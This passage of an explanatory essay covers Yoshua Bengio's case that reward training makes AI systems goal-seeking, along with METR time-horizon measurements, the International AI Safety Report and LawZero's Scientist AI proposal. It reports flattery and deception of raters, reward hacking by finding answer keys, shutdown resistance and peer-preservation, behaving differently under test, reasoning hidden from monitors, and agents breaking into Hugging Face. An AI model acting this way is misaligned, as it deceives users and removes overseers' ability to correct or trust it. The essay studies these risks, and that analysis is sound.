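A cost function C measures how bad each predicted state is, and the agent looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … . It then takes the first action, observes the result and plans again. The states are abstract summaries, for the same reason Bengio's conscious state held only a few variables. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation in *Daedalus*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) return to causal world models and to inference by optimisation, which means searching for the answer with the lowest cost.

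A language model only ever picks a next word. It may write a prediction of what an action would lead to, but no separate component computes that prediction or compares the outcomes of different plans. LeCun has also argued in talks that errors must accumulate. If each word has a probability e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n words stays on course with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per word, a 100-word answer would have a 37% chance of being right, and a 1,000-word answer would have almost no chance.

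The formula is correct only if every error is independent and final, but reasoning models often write thousands of words, notice a mistake halfway and go back. Longer chains of thought also made o1 more accurate, the opposite of what the formula predicts. GPT-5's performance against LAMA is evidence against the broader claim too, at least for problems whose rules fit into a prompt. LeCun's argument is stronger for the physical world, where nobody can write down all the rules and a robot has to learn what its actions will do.

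LeCun and Bengio both wanted machines with causal world models, but they disagree about how machines should use them. LeCun's machine is an agent by design because it acts to minimise a cost function. Bengio came to regard that combination of understanding and goals as the source of danger.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis by many experts who disagree with one another. Its conclusions are more cautious than the personal opinions in his article. The report grew out of a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, where governments agreed to support a shared assessment of the science.

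The first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, appeared in May 2024, before o1. It described "loss of control" scenarios, in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced agents. It reported "broad agreement" that existing systems posed no significant risk of this kind, because of their limited capabilities. Companies had begun to develop agents that could plan ahead and pursue goals, but these agents could still do very little.

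The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), completed by 96 experts in January 2025, described a broad consensus that current AI lacked the capabilities for loss of control, although many companies were by then investing in agents. The experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was in the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest probability but deserved attention because it would be so serious.

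Writing of the International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced results from o3, the successor to o1. Bengio added a chair's note saying that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and of abstract and scientific reasoning. He called one result a breakthrough that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. He cautioned that nobody outside the company yet knew how o3 would handle open-ended tasks in the real world.

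The pace of change led the group to publish a *First Key Update* in October 2025 instead of waiting for the next annual edition. It attributed the year's progress mainly to training in step-by-step reasoning and to extra computation when answering, and less to larger models. Systems had become better at maths, science and software but were unreliable, excelling at some tasks and failing completely at others. The experts also warned that the improvements created new problems for monitoring and control.

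More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. According to the report, agents could not yet act autonomously for long enough to cause a loss of control, though they were improving in the relevant abilities. Across all the editions, the experts agreed that current systems could not cause such a loss, but the reason had narrowed from limited capabilities in general to mainly how long an agent could work on its own.

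### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of performance on long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time t that a person needs:

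P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here σ is again the sigmoid function, and β sets how sharply the probability of success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half, so h is the model's time horizon.

A two-hour time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and a model usually finishes them several times faster than a person does. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

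In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used new, harder tasks because METR's earlier set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, horizons would have grown about sixfold since the February edition of the International AI Safety Report, so the report's judgement about autonomy may already be out of date.

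However, multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models, while difficulty did rise steadily above 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o and o1-preview both had time horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, so the first reasoning models' progress on this measure was less impressive than it looked. The correction does little to diminish the recent gains, which are above 30 minutes.

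A larger doubt concerns METR's standard tasks, which are well specified, need no background knowledge of a project, and have answers that a program can check, much like the questions used to train reasoning models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

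Evidence from everyday work supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the task horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. This does not refute METR's own results, because the comparison uses extrapolations and different tasks. But it does make it unsafe to read the 27-hour figure as the length of an ordinary assignment that a company could hand to a model.

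None of these figures measures planning in Bengio's sense, which is working out where actions lead before taking them. An agent repairing a program can make a change, run the program, read the error message and try again. It might complete a very long task this way while rarely looking more than one step ahead. The person trapped in the car in Bengio's example has to foresee what the headrest will do to the window. Blocksworld requires foresight, but it supplies all the rules, so the model needs no causal knowledge of its own. A model's time horizon could grow much longer without anyone learning how well it would plan in an unfamiliar situation where mistakes are permanent.

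Researchers can look for such plans in a model's chain of thought. In 2024, OpenAI hoped that o1's chain of thought would let its staff "read the mind" of the model, provided that it was legible and faithful to the model's actual reasoning. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as one of several changes that are weakening oversight.

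## 2025–2026: goal-seeking as the source of danger, and the Scientist AI proposal

Weaker oversight matters most if a model may be working towards something nobody asked for. Bengio thinks the usual way of training AI encourages this, and he said so with growing urgency during 2026. In February he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *The ball is in policymakers' hands* (2026). OpenAI later disclosed that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, without authorisation in July, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). On 9 September, in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called recent cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI.

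Two days later Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, offered hypotheses about the causes. His argument runs as follows:

1. Developers first train a model to imitate human text. People wrote that text while pursuing goals, so the patterns the model learns carry human goals with them.
2. Developers then use reinforcement learning in three forms. Reasoning training rewards right answers to checkable problems, agentic training rewards completing tasks in the outside world, and alignment training rewards behaviour that human raters approve of. Afterwards the model behaves as if the rewards were still coming.
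3. Some of these rewards leave the goal vague. Raters approve or disapprove without spelling out what they want, and a model can flatter them, deceive them or leave them in the dark.
4. A larger model with more training is better at finding actions that achieve its goals. Some actions help with almost any goal, such as staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it. Researchers call these instrumental goals.
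5. Misbehaviour could therefore become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change the principles of training.

Bengio adds that words like "seek" and "try" are shorthand for behaviour, as when people say a plant seeks sunlight. His argument does not require AI systems to be conscious or to have intentions like a person's.

### How well the steps hold up

Imitation probably does bring in human goals, but people write about honesty and keeping promises as well as survival and power, so imitation alone does not determine which patterns will dominate. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, Bengio discussed "peer-preservation", in which AI systems disobey instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He thought imitation explained this better than instrumental goals did, because people protect their own kind and it was unclear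 what the AI would gain from protecting others. Yet in September he wrote that collaboration also follows from reward-seeking when agents have overlapping goals. That could explain some peer-preservation without imitation.

It is less certain that reinforcement learning produces a system that works out the effects of its actions and chooses those that lead to a goal. A model might instead learn many habits, such as checking its arithmetic, that worked in training but have no common aim. The evidence on planning doesn't settle this, because an agent can finish a long task by trial and error without looking far ahead. Bengio's description should become more accurate as models get better at planning.

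The best-supported part of the argument is that the goals are vague. Raters often score text that tells them what they want to hear higher than text that is true, so training on their approval teaches models to flatter, although no developer asked for it. Checkable tasks leave gaps too, because a program that compares a model's answer with the right one gives full marks to a model that has found the answer key.

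DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a harmless precedent for instrumental goals. It learned to write long chains of thought although their length earned no reward, presumably because they led to more right answers. Staying in operation could become useful in the same way, since a system can't finish its task once it is switched off. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which some models resisted shutdown when their objectives were incomplete. But a model whose goal ends with the current answer gains nothing from running after it has answered, so the argument is stronger for agents with long-running tasks, which companies are working hard to build.

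The conclusion about severity also depends on what developers do. A more capable model finds more loopholes, but it also understands instructions better, and developers learn from each failure. Bengio calls this a game of cat and mouse and fears that the mouse is growing faster. He worries in particular that advanced models recognise tests and behave differently in them, so a model could pass without being safe. Still, he told 80,000 Hours that nobody, himself included, could guarantee that current methods will fail. He argues for an alternative because he considers even a 1% chance of catastrophe unacceptable.

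One more ordinary explanation for some of the misbehaviour is that developers wrote bad rewards and can write better ones. Bengio's account already includes flawed rewards, so the disagreement is about whether developers can repair them fast enough. Misbehaviour should decline as developers gain experience if most repairs last, but get worse if better search keeps finding new gaps in the rewards.

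Another explanation is that researchers provoke the behaviour with artificial tests. Anthropic's 2025 experiments on blackmail and self-preservation, for example, used simulated situations, and a model trained on many stories about rebellious machines may have been continuing one. The rate of misbehaviour in such tests therefore should not be taken as the rate in ordinary use. But an agent that acts out a story with real tools can still do damage, and the incidents of 2026 affected real computer systems.

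### Separating claims from facts

Bengio's answer is to keep System 2 reasoning and remove the goals. In February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a two-part system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, much like the division between knowledge and inference that Bengio and Hu had wanted in 2023. That June, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build Scientist AI. Fortune (2025) reported that its models would give probabilities instead of definite answers, with what Bengio called a "sense of humility".

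The proposal relies on the difference between predicting what agents do and being an agent. Bengio compares the predictor to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people will use it foolishly. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues developed the idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, starting with the data.

An ordinary language model trained on a flat-Earth website learns to predict its sentences. For Scientist AI, a program would first rewrite the website as a record that a particular source claimed, on a particular date, that the Earth is flat, which is true even though the claim is false. "The Earth is flat" then becomes a latent variable whose probability the system has to infer. Only direct measurements, the results of running programs and proved statements enter the data as facts.

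Bayes' rule shows why repeating a claim does not necessarily make it more credible. A flat-Earth society would be about as likely to publish its claim if the Earth were round as if it were flat, so the publication hardly changes the probability that the Earth is flat. Photographs of a round Earth from space are far more likely if the Earth is round than if it is flat. The system could explain the society's claims better by inferring that its members share a false belief.

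Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, objected that current models already reject most conspiracy theories. Bengio largely agreed, but thought the advantage would be clearer for mistakes and prejudices that most people share, which language models tend to repeat.

The system also has to learn from the facts in its training data what it means for a statement to be true. Most of these facts would come from mathematics, computing and science, but people will want to ask about politics or psychology, where the data consist almost entirely of claims. The system might therefore learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "most people would say X". Bengio and colleagues argue that real facts explain the data more compactly, because one fact can account for claims by many people in many languages. Their proposal also requires the system to estimate the probability of each claim it tries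 to explain. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested it in a working Scientist AI.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor is a neural network that receives a context x and a statement y, both in ordinary language, mathematics or code. It returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the Bayesian posterior probability that y is true. The training error must be zero only when every answer equals the exact posterior, though a real Predictor would only approximate that posterior. Bengio and colleagues cite the GFlowNet that sampled causal graphs as an early implementation.

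A single pass through the network gives a quick answer, which they compare to System 1. The Explainer supplies System 2. It proposes latent statements that might bear on the question, the Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over the possibilities. Suppose the question is whether the hull of a departing ship will disappear before its mast, and the Explainer proposes "the Earth is flat". With invented probabilities, the calculation is

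Q(hull first) = Q(flat) × Q(hull first | flat) + Q(not flat) × Q(hull first | not flat)

= 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.99 ≈ 0.989

If the Predictor's quick answer were 0.70, its answers would contradict one another, and training would penalise the contradiction. Language models receive no such training. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that their probabilities break even simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one.

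An ordinary chain of thought can look convincing without supporting the answer. In Scientist AI, each latent statement has a probability that enters the calculation, so a person can inspect the steps, and a bad argument should show up as an inconsistency. Bengio hopes this will make the system more capable as well as more honest. He told 80,000 Hours that learning causal structure should help it generalise out of distribution, a claim he has made since 2019. His earlier experiments support this on small problems, but they do not show that Scientist AI would reason better than a frontier model. Testing that would require comparing systems of similar size.

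### No reward for consequences

Finally, training must ignore what happens after people receive the answers. Suppose developers rewarded a predictor for the accuracy of its election forecasts. If voters trusted it, it could earn more reward by publishing a forecast that caused the predicted candidate to win. Bengio's more extreme example is a predictor that makes the world easier to predict by getting rid of people.

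Bengio and colleagues therefore train the Predictor only on a fixed set of past data. Developers are also not allowed to choose between saved versions based on which made better forecasts after release. They can add the observed results to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records to explain. The Predictor may still answer questions about the future, including what would happen if people saw its answer, but it gets no reward for bringing about one future instead of another.

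A guardrail then determines whether to release an answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system gives the answer and if it gives none. If answering would raise that probability too much, the system withholds the answer. Developers could put the same guardrail around an ordinary AI agent to block actions that seem too dangerous. The guardrail has a goal, to avoid harm, but people choose it and write it into code they can inspect.

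### The safety theorem

Even with this design, training might by accident produce a Predictor that systematically underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, when used behind the guardrail, it raises the odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. They prove that

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If a huge number of untrained networks with random weights were sorted into bands of similar training error, R_shell would be the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. With invented values of R_shell = 10⁻⁹ and C_bad = 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1 and would give no protection.

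The proof is short. If training multiplies the dangerous fraction in every band by at most C_bad, no band's fraction can end up above C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands cannot either. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

The argument for R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But one network's mistakes are not independent, because a single misunderstanding of how people become dependent on a chatbot could produce thousands of them. The researchers say that the calculation is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous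 networks might be much more common if the relevant mistakes hardly affect the training error.

C_bad is harder to judge. The researchers argue that it should be small because training never rewards harmful consequences and so could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. But accidental correlations can be strong, and trained networks may differ greatly from random ones with the same error. Nobody has measured C_bad. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would show that a proposed R_shell is too small, but failing to find them would not prove that the proposed value is right.

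The theorem also depends on a system that does not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the program that separates claims from facts but have no finished algorithm for it. They assume that the Predictor will interpret statements as people intend them and approach the posterior with enough computation. Even with the exact posterior, a danger could go undetected if the data contain too little information about it.

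The theorem does not cover honest mistakes of that kind or deliberate misuse. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to seize power was probably a more likely catastrophe than loss of control. A safe Predictor would not prevent such a seizure of power, which is one reason he also wants international treaties.

### Objections and replies

Anyone with an honest predictor can easily turn it into an agent by asking how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal and then taking the best one. Bengio accepts this and plans to do it himself. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he described AI without agency as the start of a path to safe agents. His agent would look for actions likely to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. An agent trained separately might learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes, so he would train the two together, in one network,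 and keep the agent away from cases where the guardrail is unsure. The plan is plausible, but the July theorem does not cover such an agent. Bengio also acknowledges that the design could not stop someone from removing the safety goal.

A network trained only to explain data, with no reward for consequences, might also develop an internal process that pursues a hidden goal and behaves well until it has a chance to act. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to distort many estimates of harm, which training penalises, and that its reasoning should appear in the Explainer's statements if it can be put into words. They concede that some of a network's beliefs might be impossible to put into words. Their reply gives reason to think a hidden goal is less likely than under reinforcement learning, but how much less again depends on C_bad.

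Good reasoning may need goal-directed search. Scientists, for example, choose experiments, and reasoning models improved through reinforcement learning on their own attempts. Bengio replies that a system can search for good explanations without having goals for what happens in the world. It could estimate which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, while a guardrail rejects harmful experiments. It could also learn from records of what other agents did. This answers the claim that prediction and useful search are incompatible, but it does not show that learning from such records would work as well as practice. Training the Predictor by rewarding the results of its own interactions would violate the theorem's conditions.

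The most practical worry is that Scientist AI will arrive too late. Bengio says it can use the same kinds of neural networks and much the same raw data as current models. LawZero plans to build the guardrail first and improve it later, rather than wait for a complete agent. It could also start from an existing language model, which would be much cheaper than training from scratch but would lose the mathematical guarantee. Wiblin estimates that a guardrail as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double the computing cost, though Bengio thinks a specialised one could need less. A full Scientist AI agent would need about as much computation as a frontier model, more than LawZero can afford. The Korea Times reported that Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million in September 2026, an amount Bengio had expected to be enough for a proof of concept.

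Bengio has meanwhile tried to slow the competition. In October, he appealed to researchers at the leading companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), and admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to continue his own work. CBS News carried another warning from him in late November, *We're racing towards huge dangers* (2026).

There are still no prototype results to show whether his alternative works. In April Bengio described two planned tests. One would train small models (fewer than about 10 billion parameters) from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. The other would retrain larger existing models and measure whether they became less deceptive without losing ability. The team had already found that most of the open models it tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training of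 any kind. Bengio suspected that their developers had trained them too closely to those benchmarks, which would make a real loss of ability hard to detect. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026.
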